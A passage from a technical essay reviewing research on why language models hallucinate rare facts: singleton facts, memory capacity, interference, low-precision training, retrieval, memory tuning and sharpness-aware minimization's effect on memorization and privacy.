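Real methods are unlikely to be this extreme. A model might give the right date a probability of 30%, well above chance but too low to be reliable. It might also stop mentioning obscure people, or abstain when asked about them. In that case, the lost facts would reduce its accuracy without adding hallucinations. A method that removed only the wording of the obituary would not change the floor.

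### Fewer false statements through overconfidence

Both bounds subtract miscalibration, so a generator's rate of false statements can fall below the singleton share if its probabilities are wrong in a way that favors true statements. Miao and Kearns tried this in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* ("monofact" means a singleton fact). They repeated some true training statements, which made models overconfident in them.

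Miao and Kearns began with bigram models, which predict each item from only the previous one. They trained the models on 10,000 film records, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. They changed how often records recurred to vary the singleton share from 0% to 100%, and hallucination rose from about 0% to about 50%. A rate below the singleton share is possible only if the models are miscalibrated, and miscalibration also rose with the share. In another test with 5,000 records, giving extra weight to 312 of them halved hallucination in some cases. Giving extra weight to every record had no effect because the relative frequencies stayed the same.

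Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four small transformers on synthetic biographies with details such as birth dates, hometowns and employers. In one run with T5-Small, about 28% of the training examples were singletons. Two-thirds of the way through training, the researchers began repeating a random 5% of the examples ten times, and hallucination fell by about 40%.

Late repetition also reduced hallucination in T5-Large, but it increased hallucination in two GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to current chatbots. For those two, repetition at the start of training reduced hallucination by 8–10%. Repetition at both stages gave no improvement in any of the four models.

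Miao and Kearns attribute the reduction to a shift in confidence. When a model generates freely, it produces facts it has learned well more often and uncertain ones less often. They warn that the model may also keep returning to the repeated facts. The shift helps less when a user has already chosen the topic, because writing more often about a favoured 5% of people does not teach the model anything new about the rest. On prompts such as "[Name]'s birthday is", the error rate of T5-Small stayed close to its level before the repetition, while in an unmodified run it continued to fall. The method therefore reduced false statements in free text but left closed-book recall worse than in the unmodified run.

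The repeated examples were chosen at random. Miao and Kearns suggest that repeating only singletons would work better, but they didn't test it. Doing so would deliberately strengthen the model's memory of rare facts, which is the opposite of suppression.

### Statements outside the training data

Miscalibration can reduce hallucination, but Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that giving up calibration altogether eliminates it only if the model never goes beyond its training data. They say a model innovates if it gives any probability to statements absent from that data. The framework assumes that the training data are true, so every hallucination is an innovation.

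Conversely, a model that innovates also hallucinates with high probability. If at most K statements are true and the training data omit |U| possible statements, each equally likely to be true, then any one omitted statement is true with probability at most K/|U|. A model that innovates gives some probability to at least one omitted statement, so it hallucinates with probability at least 1 − K/|U|, whether or not it is calibrated.

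That theorem establishes only that some hallucination occurs, possibly at a tiny rate. Das and Srivastava also show that, with a probability of at least 1 − d,

hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K/(d|U|)),

where d is any chosen risk between K/|U| and 1. Among birthday statements about people absent from the corpus, one in 365 is true. Setting d to 5%, we can be 95% sure that at least 94% of the probability a model gives to such statements goes to false ones.

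Kalai and Vempala have a version of their bound that needs fewer assumptions, but it weakens as the corpus grows and eventually guarantees nothing, which left open the possibility that enough data would solve the problem. Das and Srivastava rule this out for any model that continues to innovate. Their bound is weaker by a factor of K + 1 when expressed in terms of the missing mass. With a million true facts and a missing mass of 20%, this form guarantees only that the hallucination rate is at least about one in five million. The innovation rate is more useful, and a developer with access to the training data can estimate it.

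Das and Srivastava tested the relationship by training simple word-sequence models on 2,350 customer reviews. People and four language models judged whether each generated text could be a review. The share they rejected closely tracked the share of texts absent from the training data. But this test measures whether a text makes sense as a review, so it is weak evidence about facts.

The theory also doesn't separate a fact from its wording. A correct paraphrase of Holt's obituary would count as an innovation if we compared sentences, but not if we compared facts. Questions about hallucination require comparing facts, and by that measure a method could stop a model from copying sentences without increasing innovation.

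### Facts stored with too little information

A different bound covers facts that did appear in training. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) considers a large set of claims, of which a small random subset is true. The model sees every true claim during training, then scores each claim in the set and accepts those above a threshold. Since no pattern separates true claims from false ones, the scores can distinguish them only through what the model has stored.

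Suppose that the scores contain at most R nats of information per fact about which claims are true (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Let α be the share of true claims that the model accepts and β the share of false claims. As true claims become very rare,

β ≥ exp(−(R + h(α))/α),

where h is the binary entropy function, in nats. A model that accepts every true claim must therefore accept at least e⁻ᴿ of the false ones. With 3 nats per fact, this is 5%. That may sound small, but each person has 364 wrong dates, and about 18 of them would pass along with the right one. (This ignores the rule that a person has only one birthday, which a real model could use.)

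A stricter threshold reduces these errors but also rejects some true claims. If the model accepts only half of the true claims, the lower bound on β falls from 5% to about 0.06%. The model can't accept every true claim and keep β negligible unless it stores more about each fact. A suppression method that reduces the information stored per fact therefore worsens the tradeoff between losing true answers and accepting false ones.

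Xu and colleagues also study worlds that contain rules as well as isolated facts. If Alice's father is Bob and Bob's mother is Carol, a model that knows the rule can work out that Carol is Alice's grandmother. They divide everything the model stores about its training data into information about the rules, information about isolated facts, and excess memorization, which is information about which examples happened to be in the training set. If the total is at most C nats and the model accepts all n₁ isolated facts, then

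C_rule + C_gen + n₁ ln(1/β) ≤ C.

C_rule is the information needed to identify the rules, and C_gen is a lower bound on excess memorization, calculated from the gap between training and test loss. Xu and colleagues don't test any suppression method, but the two memory terms suggest that removing excess memorization would leave more room for facts, while lowering C as a whole would leave less. The rules would take up their part of C first, so the reduction would fall on the isolated facts.

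Xu and colleagues trained transformers with 0.66 to 18.4 million parameters on artificial facts, including 24,704 isolated ones. For each model, they set the threshold low enough to accept every true fact, then counted the false claims that also passed. With the number of training facts unchanged, models that had to learn 6,400 rules generally accepted more false claims than models of the same size that had to learn 16 or 256. Larger models accepted fewer false claims. The results fit a shared budget, but they did not measure how much information went to the rules and how much to the facts.

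## Limited storage and where rare facts are kept

A model can also lose facts that appeared in its training data, because its weights hold a limited amount of information. One bit settles a choice between two equally likely options, so storing a birthday, one day out of 365, takes log₂ 365, or about 8.5 bits. A year of birth from the past century takes another 6.6 bits. The model must also connect the date to the right person, which can take more bits than the date itself.

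### Capacity in bits per parameter

The best-known estimate of how much a model can store comes from Allen-Zhu and Li, who trained models on synthetic facts for *Physics of Language Models* (2024). After training on each fact 1,000 times, a model held about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, or weight, and that figure hardly varied with the model's design. A model with 7 billion parameters could therefore store about 14 billion bits, enough for 1.6 billion birthdays if it stored nothing else. Allen-Zhu and Li think that capacity exceeds what English Wikipedia and textbooks contain.

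In 2025, Morris and colleagues measured a memorization capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter in GPT-family models. They trained the models on uniformly random data, which contain no patterns, so a model could predict only what it had memorized. With larger datasets, the amount memorized rose and then levelled off at the model's capacity.

The two experiments count different things, so the higher figure doesn't mean that models got better at storing facts between 2024 and 2025. A model trained on random data can devote all its weights to storage, and every bit it stores counts. A model that learns facts from text must also learn how the sentences work and which details belong to which name, but Allen-Zhu and Li count only the knowledge. This probably explains much of the difference between the figures.

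Other measurements show how much the result depends on the setup. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) follows the method of Morris and colleagues with random labels and a different small transformer, and gets about 0.78 bits per parameter. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) gets either 0.72 or about 2.2, depending on whether the calculation includes the embeddings (the weights that represent individual tokens). In practice, models need many exposures to fill their capacity. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that a model would need about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data to memorize every fact in Wikidata, the database that accompanies Wikipedia.

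Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, argue that a model has far less room for rare facts than its parameter count suggests. As in the shared budget that Xu and colleagues describe, isolated facts compete for capacity with structure such as grammar and logic. Structure helps with nearly every text, so a model lowers its loss most by learning it first, and rare facts get the remaining capacity. Guo and Li add that common regularization techniques reduce the total capacity, and that rare facts are at a disadvantage because they can't be compressed. They cite an experiment by Pan and colleagues with 400,000 synthetic profiles. For people who appeared four times in training, a model with about 253 million parameters reached only about 40% accuracy, and one with 7.2 million got almost everything wrong. The models still wrote fluent profiles, but with false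 details.

### Why a model short of memory accepts false claims

Guo and Li's main theorem offers an explanation for such inventions. Its setting resembles that of Xu and colleagues' bound, in that the model has seen every true claim and scores a long list of claims, most of them false. Here the score is a confidence between 0 and 1. Claims the model never saw count as false, so the theorem does not involve the missing mass. The loss is −ln x for a true claim with confidence x, and −ln(1 − x) for a false one.

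With unlimited memory, the model would give 1 to every true claim and 0 to every false one. With less, Guo and Li prove that only one arrangement is best, in the limit where true claims are very rare:

- Every true claim gets the same confidence, x*.
- A fraction q* of the false claims also gets x*.
- All the other false claims get 0.

This takes log₂(1/q*) bits per fact, so the amount of memory alone determines q*.

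Bloom filters, which are compact data structures for checking whether an item is on a list, save space in a similar way. Imagine that a model stores a 5-bit fingerprint of each true claim and accepts a new claim if it matches the fingerprint in the corresponding place. True claims always match, and false ones match by chance one time in 32. About 11 of the 364 wrong dates for each person would therefore pass as true. (As before, this ignores the rule that a person has only one birthday.)

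Forgetting a fact completely would be worse, because the model would have to give it a confidence of 0, like an ordinary false claim, and the loss on a true claim with a confidence of 0 is infinite. Giving every claim a middling confidence would also waste information, because claims that don't match are certainly false and are best given a confidence of 0. Among the claims that do match, the model can't tell which are true.

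x* depends on how training weights the two kinds of error. If true and false claims have equal total weight, the loss is lowest at x* = 1/(1 + q*), which is 97% with 5 bits per fact. But false birthday claims outnumber true ones by 364 to 1. If training weighted them in that proportion, x* would be 8%, because each right date shares its score with about 11 wrong ones. The theorem therefore predicts confident errors only when training gives true claims much more weight than their share of all possible claims.

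Whatever the value of x*, a confidence threshold can't remove these errors without also removing the facts. Guo and Li also show that the tradeoff Xu and colleagues describe, between accepting false claims and rejecting true ones, applies to any rule for turning scores into yes-or-no decisions.

To test the theorem, Guo and Li trained small transformers to recognize 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. The models did give some false strings about the same confidence as the true ones. In a model with one parameter per string, the scores took only about 12% more information than the theoretical minimum. Weighting the true strings more heavily improved recall but sharply increased confident errors. When the true strings had little weight, the scores for both true and false strings spread out, which the theorem doesn't predict.

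Experiments with Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained language model, gave similar results with 10,000 random ID numbers or real ISBNs. These experiments used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices called adapters. The adapters stored only 0.17 to 0.27 bits per trained parameter, far below the capacities above.

The theorem shows that accepting some false claims can be the best use of limited memory, but it doesn't show how many of a chatbot's errors have this cause. Ordinary pretraining doesn't label claims as true or false, and users ask a model to write answers rather than judge a list of claims.

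### When recall errors become unavoidable

Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, study questions that a model has to answer, such as "When was Maren Holt born?" Suppose that each question has K equally likely answers and that the model has r bits of memory for each fact it saw. It can keep its error rate on those facts down to D only if

r ≥ log₂ K − h(D) − D log₂(K − 1),

where h is the binary entropy function, now in bits. With K = 365, perfect recall takes 8.5 bits per fact, and the lowest possible error rate rises as memory falls:

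| Bits per birthday | Lowest possible error rate |
|---|---|
| 8.5 | 0% |
| 8 | 3.5% |
| 6 | 21% |
| 4 | 42% |
| 2 | 66% |
| 1 | 80% |

The proof uses a counting argument. M people can have 365ᴹ combinations of birthdays, but a memory of B bits has only 2ᴮ states, so each state must stand for many combinations. If the model may get a fraction D of the birthdays wrong, one state can cover every combination that differs from the model's answers in that state for at most a fraction D of the people.

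An efficient code of this sort makes fewer errors than simply forgetting some of the dates. With 4.26 bits per birthday, half of what perfect recall takes, a model that stored half of the dates exactly and guessed the rest would be wrong about 50% of the time, whereas the formula allows an error rate of 39%.

Wang and colleagues then include questions about people who never appeared in training, which the model can only guess. If M of the N possible questions appeared, the overall error rate is at least

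(M/N) δ(B/M) + (1 − M/N)(1 − 1/K),

where δ(r) is the lowest error rate with r bits per fact, as in the table. More data shrinks the second term but spreads the memory more thinly in the first. An ideal learner can ignore facts it has no room for, so extra data need not hurt it. Recall of the older facts suffers when all of them have to share one fixed memory.

The bound does not include the storage needed for names. If a model must also record whose birthdays it has stored, and it has stored one in every thousand, it needs about 11 more bits for each birthday stored.

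To look for the effect in real models, Wang and colleagues used LoRA to teach them made-up facts that each linked a random name to a digit from 0 to 9. These are the error rates of Qwen3-8B on direct questions after ten passes through the data, where guessing would give 90%:

| Facts taught | Rank 4 | Rank 16 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 5.2% | 3.2% | 2.1% |
| 2,048 | 11.8% | 4.7% | 3.0% |
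| 8,192 | 70.4% | 38.2% | 10.5% |
| 28,672 | 88.4% | 86.2% | 71.2% |

After learning 8,192 facts, another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, got 33% of direct questions wrong and 57% of paraphrased ones. Shared structure reduced the error rate on 28,672 questions from 87%, when every answer was independent, to 56%, when each basic fact determined the answers to ten questions.

The pattern agrees with the theory, but a full memory is probably not the reason for these failures. The largest set of digits contains only about 95,000 bits, and even the smallest adapter for a model of this size has millions of parameters. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that rank is only a rough measure of memory and that the training procedure also affects how much memory an adapter can use, so a model can fail to keep a fact even when it has room for it.

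### How common material overwrites rare material

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, trace such losses to gradient interference, in which an update for common material undoes an earlier update for rare material. This can happen when both updates affect the same weights, because after each batch of examples, training uses the gradient to move the weights in the direction that lowers the loss on that batch.

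The first analysis uses a mixture of simple regression tasks. To solve a task, the model must represent certain features of the input. Each feature's utility is the frequency of its task multiplied by the feature's importance to that task, and a model with room for N features ends up keeping the N with the highest utility. In a small model, common tasks still have unlearned features with higher utility than the rare task's best feature, so updates from the common tasks keep displacing it. A large model has little left to learn from the common tasks, so their updates become weak and the model retains the rare feature until its task appears again.

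In one test, the researchers withheld a rare task for 1,280 steps at a time and then supplied all the missed examples at once, so the task's overall frequency didn't change. Small models learned something from each batch but lost nearly all of it before the next, while larger models kept enough to improve from batch to batch.

Huang and colleagues then trained OLMo language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens. They inserted examples of two artificial tasks into ordinary text: comparing tokens by a hidden order, and modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. They varied the frequency of these examples from about 1,000 per batch to one every ten batches. Only the larger models learned the tasks at the lower frequencies.

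They also measured how closely updates from ordinary text aligned with the direction that would improve the comparison task, where 0 means no alignment. In the 20-million-parameter model, the alignment averaged 0.10 and varied widely between batches, so ordinary text kept disturbing the weights that the task needed. In the 1-billion-parameter model, it averaged less than 0.0001.

Both tasks follow rules, so they provide only indirect evidence about birthdays. A model can work out the rule for clock arithmetic by seeing more examples, but a singleton fact appears once, and the model has to keep the effect of that single update until training ends. If interference works the same way for facts, it would help explain why frontier models encode most of the facts researchers have tested, while small models miss many.

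### Low-precision training

Developers can save computing power by training with less precise numbers, but rounding adds noise to the updates. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *What the Loss Curve Misses*, compared BF16, a common 16-bit format, with NVFP4, a 4-bit format from Nvidia. They trained small transformers on synthetic biographies of people who each appeared between 1 and 256 times. The 4-bit models needed 1.32 times as many exposures per fact to reach the same recall, or 1.52 times as many when the biographies were mixed into web text. Yet loss on held-out text was only 0.5% higher in the first case and 2% higher in the second.

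This gap in recall is hard to see in the loss because the loss mainly reflects frequent facts. In the synthetic data, people who appeared 256 times accounted for half of the tokens used to state facts, and recall for these people was high in both kinds of model. By the end of training, the largest gap was 11 to 12 percentage points, for people who appeared two to four times.

Lu and Zhang also added artificial noise to 16-bit training, at twice the strength of the NVFP4 error. Noise makes the optimizer take smaller steps, so they compared these runs with noiseless ones at a correspondingly lower learning rate. Facts seen 64 times needed no extra exposures, while facts seen twice needed 1.3 times as many. Noise thus appeared to hinder learning more for rarer facts. However, a model also knows rarer facts less well at any given point in training, and the experiment can't separate the effect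 of rarity from the effect of how well a fact is known. In actual NVFP4 training, the increase in exposures needed was closer to the same factor for rare and common facts.

Switching to 16-bit training for the last fifth of the run did not restore the rare facts that the model had seen earlier and lost. All these models had fewer than 100 million parameters, so the size of the effect in large models is uncertain. Reducing the precision of a trained model can also remove knowledge. Allen-Zhu and Li found that rounding the weights to 8 bits did no harm, but rounding them to 4 bits cut capacity from 2 bits per parameter to 0.7.

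### Pruning and rebalancing the data

Developers can leave more room for rare facts by removing other material from the training data. Xu and colleagues cite evidence that pruning can help a model use its limited capacity better. They also cite a finding that a small change in the ratio of random facts to more structured data can abruptly change how much of each a model learns.

The benefit depends on what the developer removes. Suppose a model has 1 million bits for 200,000 birthdays, or 5 bits each. By the formula from Wang and colleagues, the model must get at least 31% of them wrong. If the developer removes 82,500 birthdays, the other 117,500 fit exactly, but the model has lost 41% of the total. In theory, removing some facts to save others lowers overall recall. It may still be worthwhile if the removed facts matter less, or if the model abstains when someone asks about them. Real models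 also compress less efficiently than the formula allows, so pruning could work better in practice. Removing text that takes up capacity without containing useful facts avoids this tradeoff.

A filter can easily remove too much. *SynthSentry* (2026), which presents a method for detecting machine-generated text in training data, includes a small test with 37 short documents, eight of which contained the facts being tested. After the filter had removed nearly all the machine-generated text, it began to delete the fact documents. Six remained in one run and five in another, and recall fell to 75% and 62.5%. A singleton fact is especially vulnerable to such mistakes because no other document contains it.

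Developers can also show a model the important material more often. Huang and colleagues suggest that this may be cheaper than building a larger model. Lu and Zhang suggest it as a way to offset the drawbacks of 4-bit training, though they haven't tested its effect on other abilities. Allen-Zhu and Li found that adding a website's domain name to its documents also helps, since the model can learn which sources are rich in facts. These methods help with the schoolteacher's birthday only if the developer or the model can recognize that the obituary is worth learning.

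### Parameters that a model fetches by topic

In *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues (2026) store rare knowledge in separate parameters that the model loads only when needed. Their team at Apple sorted 3.2 billion web documents into 16 broad clusters, then divided each cluster into 16 smaller ones, and so on for four levels. Each cluster has its own block of parameters. For each training document or user question, the system finds the closest cluster at each level and adds the matching blocks to a small "anchor" model. The anchor learns from every document, but each block learns only from documents in its own cluster, so unrelated text can't overwrite it.

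An anchor model with 160 million parameters scored 34.1% on benchmarks that require specific knowledge. With 18 million more parameters fetched for each question from a memory bank of 4.6 billion, it scored 40.3%. A conventional model with 410 million parameters scored 40.9%. Extra training explains only a little of the gain, because the same anchor model scored 35.7% when the 18 million added parameters were the same for every question.

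The improvement was greater for rare facts. Pouransari and colleagues asked models for the atomic numbers of the chemical elements. For the fifth of elements that appear least often in the training data, a 1.4-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 17% to 83% when it could fetch about 10% more parameters. Even these elements probably appear many times in a corpus of 4.3 trillion tokens, so the result doesn't show that the method works for facts that appear only once.

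Recall now depends on finding the right block. When the researchers cut off access to the best-matching sixteenth of the bank, the 410-million-parameter model's accuracy on atomic numbers fell from 70% to 20%. This dependence is an advantage for someone who wants to delete private information. Fetching the wrong block was no worse overall than having no memory. The method also needs far more storage, because it reduces competition between facts by adding billions of parameters that are inactive most of the time.

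### Set-aside neurons

*Memorization Sinks* (2025) uses a similar separation within a single model. All the training data shares some neurons, while each training sequence has its own set of memorization neurons, which switch on only for that sequence. Training on other text rarely changes these neurons, which protects what they store from being forgotten. In experiments that tracked the loss on a single memorized example, a model with standard training repeatedly learned and forgot the example, while the memorization neurons retained it.

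According to Pouransari and colleagues, the method dedicates a fraction of the neurons in each layer, such as 30%, to memorization and then discards them when people use the model, for the sake of privacy and generalization. This purpose is nearly the opposite of Apple's. A fact that appears in many differently worded documents should still reach the shared neurons, but a fact that appears in only one sequence may well disappear along with that sequence's wording. Keeping the memorization neurons would not fully solve this, because a new question has no assigned set of them, and the system would need some way to choose the right set.

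### Retrieval

Retrieval keeps facts in documents outside the model's weights, and a search system adds the relevant documents to the user's question. Guo and Li note that the memory limit then no longer applies. But the system must find the right document, and the document must be correct.

Pouransari and colleagues compared retrieval with their own method, using the same tool to select documents and parameter blocks. These are the results for models with 410 million parameters (the baseline is lower than above because the prompts contained no examples):

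| Setup | Added storage | Computation | Specific-knowledge score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | None | 1× | 38.5% |
| Retrieval from the training corpus | 70 TB | 2.3× | 38.1% |
| Retrieval from Wikipedia | 21 GB | 1.7× | 41.6% |
| Fetched parameters | 25 GB | 1.1× | 44.5% |

Combining Wikipedia with fetched parameters raised the score to 45.7%. The poor result with the training corpus probably reflects the low quality of many web pages. The comparison also favours fetched parameters, since these small models had no post-training to help them use documents. Pouransari and colleagues acknowledge that a better retrieval system is possible. Retrieval has an advantage for singleton facts because a stored document stays the same as the model learns other things. However, the collection has to include the fact, and Wikipedia is unlikely to contain a schoolteacher's obituary.

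### Training key facts to near-zero loss

*Banishing LLM Hallucinations Requires Rethinking Generalization* (Li, Consul and colleagues, 2024) proposes to keep training a model on selected facts until its loss on them is almost zero. Li, Consul and their colleagues all worked at Lamini, which has sold the method as Lamini Memory Tuning and so had a commercial interest in the result.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, after replacing the answers with random 32-character strings. The loss came close to zero after about 100 passes, as it did with the real answers. The model's answers to unrelated questions remained mostly the same. They also report that a model with perfect recall of the chosen facts and one with no recall scored about the same on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. But they give no MMLU figures, and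 they illustrate the unchanged answers with only a few examples.

The experiment shows that a model can learn some arbitrary strings exactly, but not that storage is unlimited, since TruthfulQA has fewer than 1,000 questions. Li and colleagues say that 2 billion extra parameters could hold at least a billion facts. At 3.6 bits per parameter, that is at most 7.2 bits per fact, too few to store a birthday. A random string of 32 capital letters and digits takes about 165 bits.

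The method is also expensive. Li and colleagues estimate that 100 passes for a 400-billion-parameter model would take about three months on 350,000 chips and use $68 million of electricity. Their cheaper design, Lamini-1, has a bank of up to a million small memory modules. It selects a few, such as 32, for each question and trains only those, much as Apple's system trains only the blocks for one topic.

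Developers still have to choose the key facts, and few would choose the schoolteacher's birthday. The paper doesn't test whether the model becomes more likely to invent answers to similar questions, such as one about the birthday of another teacher with nearly the same name. This is worth checking because in Guo and Li's experiments, putting more weight on true strings made the model more confident in false ones.

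## Training penalties on sharp minima and large weights

Training chosen facts to near-zero loss makes a model depend heavily on particular examples. Most regularization tends to do the opposite. Some methods favour solutions that tolerate small changes to the weights, while others keep the weights small or stop training early. Many researchers expect these methods to reduce memorization, and if they do, models might also lose rare facts. There is little direct evidence on this. Of the studies below, only *TRAP* (Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well language models store isolated facts, and it counted every stored fact as a privacy leak. The others used images, general benchmarks or passages of text.

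### Curvature and the Hessian

We can picture the loss as the height of a landscape in which each weight is a direction. Training moves the model towards a low point, or minimum. A small change in the weights raises the loss a lot at a sharp minimum but only a little at a flat one.

The Hessian, written H, is a table of second derivatives that describes this curvature. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope along weight i changes as weight j changes. Near a minimum the slope is close to zero, so after a small move Δ

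increase in loss ≈ ½ ΔᵀHΔ.

Suppose a model has two weights and H is diagonal, with entries 100 and 1. Moving the first weight by 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5, and moving the second by the same amount raises it by 0.005. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (Watts, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines the curvature in the direction of Δ as ΔᵀHΔ divided by the squared length of Δ, which gives 100 for the first weight and 1 for the second. Researchers summarize sharpness in a single number using either the largest curvature in any direction or the trace, which is the sum of H's diagonal entries.

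### The sharpness of a single example

The same mathematics applies to the loss on one example. A model calculates the probability of each date from a score. Suppose moving the weights in some direction changes only the right date's score, at a constant rate s, and the right date has probability p. The curvature of the loss in that direction is then s²p(1 − p).

There is an informal reason to expect a large s for memorized examples. Many training examples support what a model has learned about a typical case, so small changes to the weights rarely matter. But to get Maren Holt's birthday right, the model must treat her differently from people with similar names, and this probably takes a precise adjustment that small changes can upset. (Averaging over a whole dataset can hide this, since each example may be sharp in a different direction.)

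In *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2023) found evidence for this in image classifiers, although they measured curvature with respect to an image's pixels instead of the model's weights. They nudged the pixels at random, recorded how much the slope of the loss changed, and averaged the result over all of training. The images with the highest curvature were mostly unusual, ambiguous or mislabeled. When they gave 1% of the images wrong labels, a mislabeled image had higher curvature than a correctly labeled one about 97% of the time in CIFAR-10 and 91% of the time in CIFAR-100.

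Garg and colleagues also compared their results with the memorization scores that Feldman and Zhang obtained by training thousands of models. The cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional, was 0.82 for CIFAR-100 and 0.72 for ImageNet. Even unrelated lists of positive numbers have a similarity above 0, so these figures suggest more agreement than there is. But the method picks out much the same kind of image and needs only one training run.

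However, sharpness rises and then falls as a model memorizes a date. With 365 possible dates, p(1 − p) is about 0.003 when the model is guessing, 0.25 when it gives the right date a 50% probability, and 0.01 at 99%. For the same s, sharpness is therefore far higher for a half-learned birthday than for one the model never learned or has stored firmly. A model could reduce a sharpness penalty by forgetting the date or by learning it better.

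### Sharpness-aware minimization

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which Foret and colleagues introduced in 2020, looks for weights w whose whole neighbourhood has a low loss:

min_w max_{‖ε‖ ≤ ρ} L(w + ε).

Here ε is a change to the weights and ρ is the greatest length it can have. Finding the worst change exactly would take too long, so SAM approximates it. Each update has two steps:

1. From w, move a distance ρ in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. This change is ε̂ = ρ∇L(w)/‖∇L(w)‖.
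2. Calculate the gradient at that point, return to w, and use this gradient for an ordinary training step. With plain gradient descent and a learning rate of η, the new weights are w − η∇L(w + ε̂).

Sharpness-aware minimization calculates two gradients per training step, which roughly doubles the compute needed. Bahri, Mobahi and Tay (2021), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Improves Language Model Generalization*, reduced the extra compute to about 25% by using only a quarter of each batch for the first gradient.

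SAM's objective is the ordinary loss plus the most that loss can rise under a small change to the weights. Forgetting a half-learned birthday might reduce the possible rise, but it increases the ordinary loss. Learning the birthday more firmly reduces both. If the model has the capacity to store the fact, SAM's objective does little to favor forgetting it.

### Whether flatter models memorize less

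SAM usually improves accuracy on new examples, which narrows the gap between training and test performance. Attackers exploit this gap, so narrowing it might seem to protect privacy. Kim, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Membership Privacy Risks of Sharpness Aware Minimization* using membership inference attacks, in which an attacker uses a model's outputs to guess whether a particular example was in its training data.

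The researchers compared SAM with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method without a sharpness penalty. In the simplest attack, the attacker assumes that an example was in the training data if the model's confidence exceeds a threshold. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Dataset | Test accuracy, SGD | Test accuracy, SAM | Attack accuracy, SGD | Attack accuracy, SAM |
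|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 80.3% | 81.6% | 77.2% | 79.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 96.0% | 96.7% | 59.4% | 61.6% |
| Purchase-100 (shopping records) | 85.5% | 85.5% | 66.8% | 67.3% |
| Texas-100 (hospital records) | 50.8% | 51.3% | 65.2% | 66.6% |
| EyePacs (retinal images) | 73.7% | 75.4% | 73.4% | 77.1% |

SAM models were at least as accurate as SGD models on every dataset, and the attack always worked better on them. The differences are small, but stronger attacks gave similar results. One of these, LiRA, compares a model's output on an example with the outputs of other models trained with and without it. Kim and colleagues trained 256 such models, each on a random half of the data. When the attack could mistake only one in 1,000 unseen examples for training data, LiRA identified 27% of the CIFAR-100 training images from SGD models and 31% from SAM models. For CIFAR-10,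 the figures were 8.8% and 12.5%.

To find out why, Kim and colleagues calculated memorization scores for SAM on CIFAR-100 with Feldman and Zhang's procedure. SAM produced fewer scores near zero than SGD and more in the rest of the range. The increase was not concentrated at the top, where mislabeled and very noisy images tend to lie. In the tiger class, the images that SAM memorized more than SGD did included close-ups of heads, tigers in water and groups of tigers. These are valid but unusual examples, which a regularizer should ideally let the model memorize.

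To see which test images benefited from SAM, the researchers measured whether many training images of the same class contributed evenly to each prediction or a handful dominated. They sorted the test images into five groups by this measure. SAM was clearly more accurate than SGD in the group that depended most on a few training images, which were themselves highly memorized. In the group with the most even influence, SGD had a negligible advantage. SAM's gains thus came mostly from atypical images, where memorization should help according to Feldman's theorem.

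Kim and colleagues also built an optimizer that seeks sharp minima by rewarding a low loss at the current weights and a high loss nearby. On CIFAR-100, the accuracy of the threshold attack fell from 77.2% with SGD to 59.7%, and test accuracy fell from 80.3% to 76.1%. Both accuracies also fell on the three other datasets in this test. Seeking sharp minima therefore reduced leakage, the opposite of what we would expect if flatter minima always meant less memorization.

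Other differences in training may explain part of the change in memorization scores, because the scores for SGD were Feldman and Zhang's published ones. An attack can also become easier even if the model stores nothing more. Kim and colleagues prove that, in a simplified linear model that fits its training data exactly, a mild penalty of SAM's type makes predictions on new examples less extreme while leaving the outputs on training examples the same, so fewer new examples are mistaken for training examples. The memorization scores and the test images still suggest that SAM stores more about unusual examples, but the leakage figures alone would not support that conclusion.

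### Flat minima in language models

The first test of SAM on language models looked encouraging for closed-book recall. Bahri and colleagues fine-tuned T5, an early Google language model, on three sets of closed-book questions. These are the shares of answers that exactly matched a reference answer:

| Model | Natural Questions | Web Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million parameters | 18.1% | 22.5% | 15.3% |
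| The same with SAM | 20.6% | 24.5% | 17.4% |
| 3 billion parameters | 27.5% | 31.6% | 31.1% |
| The same with SAM | 28.8% | 33.3% | 32.6% |

SAM also helped at the two other sizes tested. But it was applied only during fine-tuning, after ordinary pretraining had already stored most of the facts, so the model may have become better at producing what it already knew. The results don't separate common facts from rare ones, and each figure comes from a single run.

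Watts and colleagues moved SAM to pretraining, because they wanted to protect what a model has learned from later changes. If fine-tuning moves the weights by Δ, the formula above predicts how much the loss on the original data will rise:

forgetting ≈ ½ × (length of Δ)² × (curvature in the direction of Δ).

A flatter model should forget less when fine-tuning moves its weights by the same amount. Researchers pretrained models with 20 to 150 million parameters on up to 192 billion tokens, then fine-tuned them on code, mathematics, instructions or text about music. They compared 60-million-parameter models that had been pretrained on the most data and had learned the code equally well. Fine-tuning on code raised the loss on web text by about 0.5 after ordinary pretraining, but by only 0.1 after pretraining with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). SAM also lowered the curvature in the direction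 of fine-tuning, although the curvature-based formula usually overestimated the actual loss.

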